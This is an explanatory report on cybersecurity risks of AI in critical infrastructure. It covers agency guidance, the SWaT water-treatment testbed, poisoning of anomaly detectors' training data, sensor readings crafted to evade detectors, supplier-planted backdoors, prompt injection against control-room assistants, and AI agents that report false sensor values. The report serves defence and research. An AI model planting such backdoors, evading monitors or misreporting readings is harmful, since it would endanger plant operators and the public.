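# AI in critical infrastructure: cybersecurity risks and what government agencies expect of AI providers

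## Critical infrastructure, its control systems and the agencies that advise on them

Critical infrastructure means the services whose failure would seriously harm a country, such as power, water, transport, communications and health care. Engineers in these industries have long used statistical models and some machine learning, for example to forecast when a machine will break down. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also been offered language models, which answer prompts in ordinary language, and AI agents, which plan and take actions through software tools with little human intervention. Attackers have the same technology, and security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom and allied countries have responded with guidance documents, most of them voluntary, on what infrastructure owners should demand and what AI suppliers should do.

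AI has a broad meaning in this field. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies adopted the definition in US law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives set by people. This includes both chatbots and small models that estimate tomorrow's demand for water.

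### Operational technology

An infrastructure company uses information technology (IT), such as office computers, for billing, email and payroll. The computers that control its physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts as OT any programmable equipment that detects or causes changes in the physical world, along with the systems that manage such equipment.

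In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level. A small rugged computer called a programmable logic controller compares the reading with the level engineers have set and switches a pump on or off. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many such sites and displays them in a control room, where a person can intervene.

Unlike office computers, control systems used to run on special hardware, use their makers' own protocols and have no connection to outside networks. Companies have since replaced much of this with cheap standard networking, which gives them remote access and a live view of their plants but removes most of the isolation that had protected the systems.

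Security measures designed for offices often do not suit industrial plants. According to NIST, offices put the confidentiality and integrity of data first, and an outage mainly delays business. Plants put human safety first and protection of the process second, and even a moment's downtime may be unacceptable. Many processes run continuously, so rebooting, the standard fix in an office, may not be an option. Controllers handle modest amounts of data, but their messages must arrive on time. NIST also says access control should be strict, but not so strict that it hampers operators, since an engineer who has to shut a valve in an emergency should not be delayed by a login screen.

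The difference between control systems and office IT is clearest in patching. Automated tools can promptly install a security fix for office software across a company. For a control system, the vendor and then the plant's owner must test the fix, and the owner must schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. The system may then need to be validated again. Some plants run operating systems that no longer receive patches. NIST puts the life of OT equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, compared with three to five for IT. Older devices may lack encryption, error logging or even passwords, and may not have the computing power to add them. Owners can't always add protection from another firm, because some vendors withdraw support from customers who install third-party products without approval.

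AI products do not fit easily into this routine because their makers revise them often, sometimes every few months. A new version of a model is a software change, so a plant that follows NIST's advice has to test it before relying on it.

Safety and security are separate terms here. CISA and its partners use "safety" only for physical safety, the protection of people and property from the things that OT controls, such as a dam or a chemical dosing line. Security is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems. The two can conflict, and NIST puts safety first: "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." A security breach can also cause a safety failure, as when an attacker falsifies a pressure reading and a pipe bursts as a result.

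For that reason, many hazardous plants have a second line of defence called a safety instrumented system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a problem in one could not spread to the other. Some newer products combine the two, which gives plant staff more information but removes some of that separation.

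### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe the layout of a plant with the Purdue model, which arranges devices and networks in levels, from sensors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners call it "still a widely accepted framework", and took their version from a 2023 blog post at the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college. They list examples of AI at each level, some established and some only potential. The table below gives one example per level.

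| Level | What sits there | An example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valve motors | The devices supply readings that train predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | A small pre-trained model inside the controller detects anomalies on the spot |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA systems, operators' screens | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts the operator |
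| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, which are databases of past readings | A model predicts when a machine will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | A language model or agent helps with a business process that touches engineering |

Predictive models, which work on numbers from machines, typically belong to levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the company has exported from the plant. Part of the reason is surely that engineers usually add some randomness to language models, so the same prompt does not always produce the same reply. This does little harm in an office assistant but would be a serious defect in a controller.

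The level also gives a rough idea of how directly a model's error can affect the physical world. A wrong forecast at level 3 goes to a maintenance planner, who may replace a good bearing. A false alarm at level 2 distracts an operator who has other things to watch. At level 1, a controller may act on the model's output before anyone has seen it.

Real plants don't fit the diagram neatly. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. Such a device is at level 1 in the diagram, but its data may go straight to a vendor's cloud, bypassing every level in between. NIST describes an alternative model for networked industrial equipment, with three tiers (edge, platform and enterprise), in which the platform tier can run in a data centre far from the plant. To know what an AI product can reach, an owner has to trace its connections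 as well as find its place in the diagram.

### Who is responsible for what

Suppose the company that made a water utility's pump controllers also sells it software to predict pump failures. The model in that software comes from a third firm, with which the utility has never dealt. The utility is the operator, the organisation that owns or runs the infrastructure. The company that sells the software is the OT vendor, and the firm that developed the model is the AI provider.

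CISA and its partners compare this arrangement to cloud computing, where the customer and supplier are each responsible for part of the system, and they want the operator to settle in advance who does what. The division depends partly on what each party can know. The AI provider knows which data trained the model and how it performed in tests. The OT vendor knows how its product uses the model's output and whether the model runs on site or in a cloud. Only the utility knows its own pumps and staff, and how a loss of water would affect the town.

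A few ordinary events show where the joins are:

- The AI provider discovers that the model gives bad advice about one type of pump. It tells its customer, which is the vendor. The utility finds out only if the vendor passes the warning on, so the utility needs a contract that obliges the vendor to do so.
- The utility changes its pumping schedule. The new readings no longer resemble the data that trained the model, and its forecasts get worse, a problem that engineers call drift. Neither supplier may be in a position to notice. The utility has to compare the forecasts with what the pumps actually do.
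- The vendor releases an update containing a new version of the model. Vendor and utility both have to test it, as with any other change to a control system.
- A pump fails without warning and floods a building. The suppliers may owe the utility money, depending on the contract and on national law. But the utility's staff were running the pump. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," CISA and its partners write, and they expect operators to revise their own safety procedures to cover failures of the AI.

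The utility has no contract with the AI provider, so it has to go through the vendor to get a warning, a test result, an account of the training data or anything else it wants from that firm. Advice to operators therefore reaches AI providers indirectly, and it has less effect if the operator is a small water company and the vendor is a large manufacturer.

One company can fill more than one of the three roles. A vendor may train its own model. A utility may build one in house, which gives it complete control over the design but also means it must do the provider's work. Other cases involve more parties, such as an integrator that installs the system or a contractor that runs it.

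### The agencies and their powers

Most of the published advice on AI in infrastructure comes from agencies that cannot order a private utility to follow it. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the main US civilian agency for defending infrastructure against cyberattack. It can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies about their own networks, but it does not license water plants or approve the software they use. In 2022 Congress told it to write rules requiring infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents.

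The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The NSA (2026) describes its field as cryptology, which includes both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Its authority over computers outside the agency is greatest for national security systems, the networks that handle military and intelligence work. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, develops standards, guidelines and tests that organisations may adopt. It has no enforcement role in this area. President Donald Trump gave all three agencies a role in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He assigned the work in its section on deploying the most advanced models securely to the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through CISA, and told them to consult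 the Commerce Department through NIST.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also combines intelligence with cyber defence, and publishes its advice through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. Both advise companies and help them during attacks, but neither regulates power or water companies. They can also draw on what their intelligence colleagues know about attackers.

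Other bodies have the power to compel operators. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a non-profit, writes and enforces cyber security standards for the power grid under the oversight of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In Britain, sector regulators such as Ofgem, for energy, enforce the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. In Australia, the Department of Home Affairs administers the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. These rules apply to operators and cover security in general. Laws aimed at AI itself, such as the EU's AI Act, are newer.

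The December 2025 principles for AI in operational technology are joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. CISA and the ASD led the work, and the NSA, the FBI, the British NCSC and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand joined them. Companies including the oil company BP and the security firm Darktrace also contributed. A vendor that sells in all seven countries gets one set of expectations instead of the seven it might have had otherwise.

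The guidance does not create a legal duty. "All actions taken under this document are voluntary," the nine agencies wrote in their disclaimer, and they added that nothing in it overrides existing law. Other joint guidance uses similar language. In October 2026, the NSA announced a set of practices on AI incidents that organisations were "strongly encourage[d]" to adopt. Such advice becomes binding only if someone with more leverage takes it up, for instance when an operator copies a recommendation into a purchase contract or a regulator writes it into a rule.

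### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that tells federal departments to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the change applies to websites, reports, policy papers and other official material from that date on, but existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The president's science adviser is to propose a new legal definition to Congress, but for now SI includes everything that US law already defined as AI.

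CISA and its partners used the same definition for AI in December 2025, so the pump software in the example above is now called Super Intelligence instead of AI. The new name is easy to misunderstand. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Trump prefers the new name ("It's not artificial, it's super"), but some federal agencies still use the old one.

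Two bodies that write guidance for infrastructure have new names as a result. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, a co-author of the December 2025 principles, is now the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming is uneven, even within NIST. Its web page *Super intelligence*, which dates from 2017, has the new title, but the first framework listed there is still called the AI Risk Management Framework.

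The NIST centre is small for the work it has to do. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the reporter, Garance Burke, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. This worries critics who want the centre's findings kept free of politics, while others think the closer tie could bring it more money and prominence. The centre has also reportedly stopped publishing its research, including its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. On 24 November it did ask for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much a model adds to what its users can do. However, the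 draft covers methods, and an operator choosing a product would learn more from the test results that the centre no longer publishes.

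## How a learned model fails or is attacked inside a water treatment plant

The best-studied water treatment plant in this field is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) in Singapore, which has no customers. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, opened it in March 2015. Research groups around the world have used its records to train learned models, meaning software that gets its behaviour from training data instead of from rules written by a programmer. The models monitor the plant's readings and raise an alarm when they look wrong. They don't operate the valves, but their mistakes can still do damage because people act on the alarms and relax when there are none.

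### The plant and its data

iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes six stages. Raw water enters a tank (stage 1), and the plant then disinfects it and adjusts its acidity (2). Ultrafiltration takes out solids and bacteria (3). Ultraviolet lamps remove the chlorine (4), which would damage the membranes of the reverse osmosis unit (5). The last stage stores the purified water and uses the rejected stream to wash the filters (6). The plant treats only about 19 litres a minute, but it has industrial controllers, a SCADA system and a historian, and its network follows the Purdue model.

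*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes an eleven-day run of a water treatment plant that began in December 2015. The researchers recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second, for a total of 946,722 samples. They left the plant alone for seven days and attacked it on the other four. The paper lists 36 attacks, while iTrust now lists 41. The researchers usually altered sensor values on their way to the controllers. In one attack, they raised the reported level in a filter tank to 1,100 millimetres for seven minutes. The controller responded as if there were too much water and kept pumping, while the real level fell below its low mark. A long enough attack could have emptied the tank and damaged the pump.

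A typical detector is trained only on data from the week without attacks. It learns how the readings change together, for instance that a tank's level rises when its inlet valve is open and its pump is off. In operation, it estimates each reading, compares the estimate with the reported value, and combines the errors into a score. It raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The detector can therefore catch a false tank level that is inconsistent with the flow meter readings.

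Researchers usually grade these detectors with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of attack readings the detector catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attack readings it misses. The score can mislead because a long attack contributes more readings than a short one. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, point out that a single long attack supplies more than 40% of SWaT's attack data. A simple neural network in their comparison scored 0.72 although it noticed only 5 of the 41 attacks. Their own model scored 0.77 and noticed 15. An operator would prefer the version whose threshold they changed to limit false alarms. It noticed 20 attacks, but its F1 score fell to 0.03, largely because it now reacted to sudden changes and did not keep flagging an attack already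 under way.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector divides time into 10,000 windows, 10 of which contain an attack, and catches 9 of those 10. If it also raises an alarm in 1% of the 9,990 windows without an attack, staff get about 100 false alarms along with the 9 real ones, so about 8% of alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate is 0.01% instead, there is about one false alarm, and about 90% of alarms are real.

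The share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of windows that contain an attack, d is the share of those windows that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, this share depends mostly on the ratio of f to p. The last column of the table below assumes one window every ten seconds, the interval Koistinen and colleagues used.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms over time |
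|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 8% | 86 a day |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% | 9 a day |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% | 6 a week |
| 0.0001% | 0.01 | 99.9% | 3 a year |

Test data can hide this problem. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the SWaT data in which attacks make up 12% of the readings. On data like that, about 93% of the alarms from a detector with a 90% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would be correct, but that share would fall to 8% if attacks filled one window in a thousand.

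Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% is high, because it means ten false alarms in about 28 hours. At 0.01%, a plant that suffers one attack a year would still get some 300 false alarms a year. Koistinen and colleagues could not reliably push their rate below 0.1%, because SWaT's record of normal operation is too short. They cite the view that even one false alarm in six months can be too many in industry. Getting down to one in six months would require a rate roughly a thousand times lower than 0.1%.

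Each alarm takes up staff time, since an operator may have to check a second sensor, send a colleague to look at the tank or stop a pump that was working properly. CISA and its partners warn that alarm errors distract operators, add to their mental load and can lead to further mistakes. If eleven alarms in twelve are false, a busy operator can reasonably give the next one less attention, so nobody may respond to an attack even though the model detected it.

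### When the plant changes

A detector's false-alarm rate can change after installation because the plant's normal readings drift. Ageing sensors, a different source of water or a new pumping schedule can all cause drift, and it appears even within the original eleven days of SWaT data. *DAICS* (2020), an early detector project, reports that a conductivity meter in the second stage, AIT201, read between 251 and 272 microsiemens per centimetre in the training data, while its normal readings in the test data ranged from 168 to 267. A backup pump also entered a state that it had never been in during training. Both devices were working properly, but a model that had learned the first week's patterns could have raised a false alarm.

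To test their model over a longer period, Koistinen and colleagues trained it on the 2015 data and ran it on six days of normal operation from 2017. About 1% of windows set off an alarm, which amounted to three to four alarms an hour, all of them false. Many came from AIT201, the meter that had shifted in 2015.

Koistinen and colleagues found that either moving the alarm threshold to suit the 2017 data or training a new model on that data brought false alarms back under control. But neither the adjusted model nor the new one could detect attacks effectively in the plant's 2019 data. The researchers suspect that the testbed's configuration had changed, so the old relations between readings no longer held. The evidence on missed attacks is thin, and weaker than the evidence on false alarms, because the 2019 recordings of the physical process last eight hours and contain 11 attacks.

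A plant can look for drift directly. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) describes a separate check that detects a change in operating conditions, suspends the alarms, retrains the model on data from the new conditions and switches the alarms back on. This avoids many false alarms, but the plant has no detector while the alarms are off, and it has to be sure that the new data are normal.

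### Poisoned training data

An attacker can exploit retraining through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai's *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) covers detectors in industrial plants that keep learning from new readings while in service. If someone can influence those readings, the detector may learn to treat an attack as normal operation.

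Many plants instead train a model on archived records and refresh it occasionally, which is the case Ozbek and colleagues studied. The training data can be corrupted without an attacker. If a technician forgets to label an incident in the log or merges two exports badly, an hour of trouble can appear as normal operation in the next training set. An intruder who can edit the historian could produce the same result on purpose.

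Researchers trained 11 detectors on SWaT readings, first on clean normal data and then with attack readings mixed in and presented as normal. The added readings equaled 1% to 10% of the clean data. For most of the detectors, 1% is about 45 minutes of data at one reading a second.

The best detector on clean data, a neural network that examines sequences of readings, fell from an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.44 when the team added 1% of randomly chosen attack readings to the training data. Three detectors that compare each new reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell further, from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. This makes sense, because an attack reading no longer looks unusual when its neighbours are also attack readings. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method that summarises how readings vary together, started at 0.81 and lost no more than 0.05 in any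 condition. It also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with 140 seconds for the neural network.

The comparison that seems to favour PCA for a small utility has a weakness. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues shuffled the readings before dividing them into training and test sets, so neighbouring seconds could end up in both. The training set also included normal readings from the attack period, so the models faced less of the drift described above. A support vector machine, another older method, scored 0.81 in their tests and resisted poisoning well, but when Koistinen and colleagues kept the data in time order, their support vector machine scored 0.24 and raised alarms in 86% of the quiet windows. The two teams prepared their data and tuned their models differently, so shuffling may not fully explain the gap. Still, it would be rash to buy a detector for its resistance to poisoning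 before testing it on data recorded after the training period.

Ozbek and colleagues also kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, and say that this may be optimistic. It probably is, because *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) mentions an attack in which researchers poisoned the calculation that learns the threshold.

### Readings shaped to deceive

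An attacker can also fool a trained model without tampering with its training data, by altering the sensor readings it receives. A single false reading for one tank would conflict with the other sensors, so the attacker changes several readings together until the overall pattern looks normal to the model. An attacker can instead make small changes that set off an alarm when nothing is wrong.

Early work on SWaT showed that an attacker could evade detection without controlling the whole plant. As *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) recounts, Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks from a neural network in 2020 by falsifying, on average, 2.87 of the 12 sensors it monitored. Erba and colleagues found in the same year that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the readings. Changes that respected the physical relations between sensors worked better.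 Later researchers have tried to develop attacks that require less of the attacker, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* itself leaves every value intact and changes only when network messages arrive. iTrust has meanwhile given defenders a harder test. According to its *Datasets*, it has run exercises since 2017 in which participants attack the plant live, to find out which detection methods and products detect the attacks.

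In a more recent experiment, *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025) assumed that the operator had secured the target sensor, such as the level meter on a tank, and that the attacker could alter only 5 of the plant's 51 signals, each by no more than a tenth of its range. The two detectors they tested evaluate each sensor partly from its neighbours' readings. This is normally a strength, but here it let false readings from other sensors distort the results for the protected one. One detector's F1 score fell from 0.85 to 0.38 and the other's from 0.88 to 0.44.

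Some of that damage needed little skill. When Xaviar and Ardakanian put random values into randomly chosen signals, the first detector dropped to 0.57, though the second held at 0.80. They treat a change of a tenth of a sensor's range as imperceptible, but in a large tank that could be a lot of water. The attacker also needs considerable access: the readings of every sensor in transit, the model's map of how sensors relate, and the ability to query the model and study its answers. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025), which looks for deceptive inputs that still obey the relations between readings, assumes complete knowledge of the model. These experiments measure what a capable intruder could do after getting in, but give little evidence of how often this would happen.

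### Cloud links, slow answers and models from outside

A utility that lacks the computers or staff to run a model on site may rent one in a vendor's cloud. Readings then have to leave the plant, usually from the historian, and the model's alarms have to come back. If the vendor uses a standing two-way connection for this, anyone who breaks into the vendor has a possible route into the plant. The SCADA system needs particular care because at SWaT, as in many plants, it can override the controllers. The danger is lower if the plant sends data out without leaving a permanent way in.

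A central store of operational data could also help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect, according to CISA and its partners. A model trained on such data may retain traces of it long after the original readings are no longer useful. Some plants avoid the problem by keeping everything on site. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant by the equipment maker GE Vernova that runs on local hardware at two gas power plants, where site policy keeps operational data from leaving.

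One limit of local models is speed. The turbine controllers in Fu and Gabriel's study typically repeat their logic every few tens of milliseconds. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, timed language models on a single graphics card. The smallest typically took 0.23 seconds to explain an incident and the largest almost 15 seconds. At 40 milliseconds a cycle, a turbine controller would run about six cycles before the smallest model finished and more than 350 before the largest did. A person reading an explanation of a slowly filling tank would hardly notice the shorter delay and could tolerate the longer one.

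Detection takes longer than the computing time alone, because the detector has to collect enough readings to show a pattern and the attack has to disturb the process noticeably. In one SWaT attack on a level meter, the model of Koistinen and colleagues raised its first alarm about 38 minutes after the attack began.

A supplier's model may already be unsafe when it arrives. The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, could train the model to work normally except that it misses one particular combination of readings. Acceptance tests are unlikely to include that combination, so the model would pass. A digital signature would show only that nobody had altered the file since the supplier signed it, so it would not reveal earlier tampering. All the SWaT experiments described above begin with a model that the researchers trained themselves, so they do not show how common or how effective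 such tampering might be.

### An assistant that gives a false reading

Suppose the control room adds a language model, and an operator asks it for the level in the filter tank. The model reports 800 millimetres when the sensor reads 250, so the operator leaves the pump running. Even without an attacker, the tank empties much as it did in the 2015 attack.

In a *LOCA-bench* (2026) test, an AI agent had to find factory machines whose sensor readings were outside the normal range. It retrieved the correct data, but then copied a wrong value into its own code and reported a normally running machine as out of range. Engineers call such an error a hallucination, a plausible but false statement by a model. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which classifies the hallucinations of industrial AI agents, includes the case of an agent giving a result for a sensor that does not exist.

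The plant's usual checks may not catch an AI agent's hallucinations. *GridAnchor* (2026), a paper on power systems, points out that established methods look for corrupted measurements, whereas a hallucinating agent makes false claims from correct ones. The plant's sensor, network and historian could all pass inspection while the agent gives the operator a wrong number.

Language models can misidentify the cause of an abnormal reading. Klymenko tested four small models on 260 simulated incidents in a water tank and a heated vessel. For each incident, the model had to determine whether the process had really changed, the instrument was faulty or something had corrupted the data in transit. Conventional detectors identified the right cause in 90% of cases. The language models were right in 5% to 41% of cases when given the raw readings, and two of them attributed almost every incident to a faulty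 instrument. When given the detectors' evidence instead of the readings, the models were right in 47% to 59% of cases.

These mistakes matter for security because an attack like those on SWaT appears in the control room as data corrupted in transit. The conventional detectors recognised all 100 such cases, but the language models recognised only between 20 and 57, even when given the evidence. More often they mistook the problem for a failing sensor. An operator who believed that diagnosis would send a technician to replace a working sensor while the attack continued.

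Larger models would probably do better, and some evidence favours assistants. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly flagged inconsistent readings, such as a negative flow rate, and warned the operators. However, this was only one scenario, and a negative flow rate is easier to spot than a plausible but false tank reading. A plant that keeps its data on site also cannot use the strongest cloud models.

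Klymenko's solution lets the detectors decide the cause and has the language model explain the decision. Ordinary software then rejects any explanation that names a different cause or contains a number that isn't in the evidence. Of 1,300 explanations, 1,296 passed. Klymenko personally rated 50 of those and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. But the system can't correct the detectors. In the 26 incidents where they chose the wrong cause, the accepted explanations repeated it in clear, confident prose.

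Fu and Gabriel adopted a similar division of labour after their first prototype failed. It used a model that reads images to reconstruct a turbine's control logic from 6,979 pages of printed diagrams. The results looked plausible on single pages, but over the whole document only about half of the connections the model reported were right. The team then learned that the control system could export the same information directly. In the version now in use, fixed software looks up the connections and a language model explains them.

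An assistant that also reads emails or maintenance notes is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that text. Even an honest, reliable assistant can erode staff skills. Tracing the cause of a turbine shutdown can take a senior engineer hours, according to Fu and Gabriel. Few people will miss the work if an assistant takes it over, but junior engineers get to know the plant by doing it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may not notice problems it misses. No SWaT experiment measures this. The risk is probably greatest with a good model, since operators soon stop relying on a bad one. Lost skills also weaken a common safeguard, because a plant can return to manual control only if somebody on the shift still knows how to run it by hand.

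### Are these just ordinary software risks?

Much of this is not new. "AI systems are software systems," CISA and its partners write in a footnote, and they say that access control, auditing and encryption still apply. A link to a vendor's cloud is dangerous whether it carries data for a neural network or for a billing program. Slow software has never been fit for fast control, and attackers tampered with suppliers' products long before those products contained models. Simple alarms with fixed limits also ring too often if someone sets them badly. The 2015 attackers did not need to fool a model, because an ordinary controller acted on the one level reading they falsified.

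The same argument applies to some of the more exotic attacks. An intruder who can rewrite five sensor signals already has deep access to the plant, and the priority should be to keep intruders out. But deceiving the model could let the intruder stay undetected for longer.

The objection is much weaker for finding and repairing faults. An engineer can fix a bug in a controller by finding the faulty instruction, correcting it and testing the result, but a poisoned detector may have no faulty instruction. The training program worked as intended on data in which an attack was labeled as normal. To repair the model, the utility has to find the bad records and retrain it, which is possible only if the utility kept track of the training data. Deceptive readings are just as hard to fix because they exploit what the model learned instead of a coding error, so there may be nothing to patch.

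Drift also affects fixed alarm limits, but those are easier to correct. When the plant changes, an engineer can read the limit, see that it no longer fits and type in a new one. A neural network doesn't store the water's normal conductivity as a single number. What it learned about conductivity is mixed up with everything else it learned, and the two repairs at SWaT show how hard it can be to restore. Language models add another problem, because they can return a believable number that nobody ever stored, whereas a database query normally returns the stored value or an error.

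A plant's exposure to these risks depends on the model it chooses. PCA also learns from data, but in tests by Ozbek and colleagues, poisoning that halved the neural network's score barely affected PCA. A utility may reasonably accept a somewhat weaker detector that is harder to corrupt and quicker to retrain. It can also keep learned models out of its last line of defence by using, for example, a float switch that stops the pump when the tank is nearly empty, since the switch has no training data to poison.

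## Attackers who use AI: the British assessment to 2028

The intruders in the SWaT experiments began with access to the plant's network. Real attackers must first gain that access, and Britain's NCSC expects AI to help them. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the NCSC's assessment of the threat up to 2028, accompanied the agency's annual review in November 2026. It made headlines by warning that a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure will "highly likely" involve AI-powered malware by 2028. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays.

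### What the NCSC expects, and how confidently

NCSC analysts draw on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so outsiders cannot check all of their reasoning. But outsiders can see how confident the analysts are, because British intelligence assessments use a yardstick that ties each term of likelihood to a range of probabilities. The NCSC also used this yardstick in its previous assessment, from 2025. The table applies it to judgements from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, and from Constantin's account (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

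| Judgement | NCSC's term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a "force multiplier" | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| A ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure will involve AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
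| China intends to use AI against UK critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 80–90% |

A single attack would fulfil the ransomware forecast, even if AI played only a small part in the malware and nobody lost power or water. The forecast coming true would therefore not be enough to show that AI made the attack possible. Ransomware can stop a service even if it reaches only the office network, because a company that no longer trusts its computers may shut down its plant as a precaution.

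Owners of old equipment have more reason to worry about a judgement from June 2026. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC thinks attackers will "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale. "Likely" means a 55 to 75% chance, which is lower than for the ransomware attack, but the damage could be much wider.

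The NCSC considers China the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure and calls Russia the most audacious threat. Both governments have repeatedly denied similar accusations, as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) notes. The review's case studies include a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on a unit of Russia's FSB security service. If the attack had succeeded, 500,000 people could have lost power.

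States were attacking power grids before they had capable AI, and the NCSC expects AI to add mostly speed and scale. According to O'Sullivan (2026), in *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, the agency expects attackers to use AI to do more of what they already do, and does not expect them to hand whole attacks to autonomous systems.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

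Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, sees "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports Horne's explanation that organisations have tolerated weaknesses for years, and attackers can now find and exploit them on a far larger scale. Companies kept running systems that their makers no longer supported, and delayed upgrades to save money. Even state-linked hackers often get in through internet-facing applications, using flaws that already have a fix.

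The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had also given a timescale of months in a joint statement in June. *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that AI was already making intrusions more efficient.

The British incident figures fit Horne's explanation. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations started in one of four ways: attackers exploited a public-facing application, sent a phishing message, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service. All four methods are older than language models, and a typical utility is exposed to them all. For example, attackers could exploit an engineer's remote connection to a pumping station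 or misuse a contractor's forgotten login. Woollacott (2026) reports in *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that the NCSC also thinks infrastructure companies have given attackers more targets by using AI themselves.

So far, the evidence that AI helps people find flaws is much stronger than the evidence that attackers are exploiting more of them. Horne pointed out that major suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many servers and industrial devices, patched more than a thousand in one month. Yet Martin reports that experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Attackers may be slower to adopt the tools than the companies fixing the flaws, and some successful intrusions may not be known yet.

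### Why the patch wave is hardest on a plant

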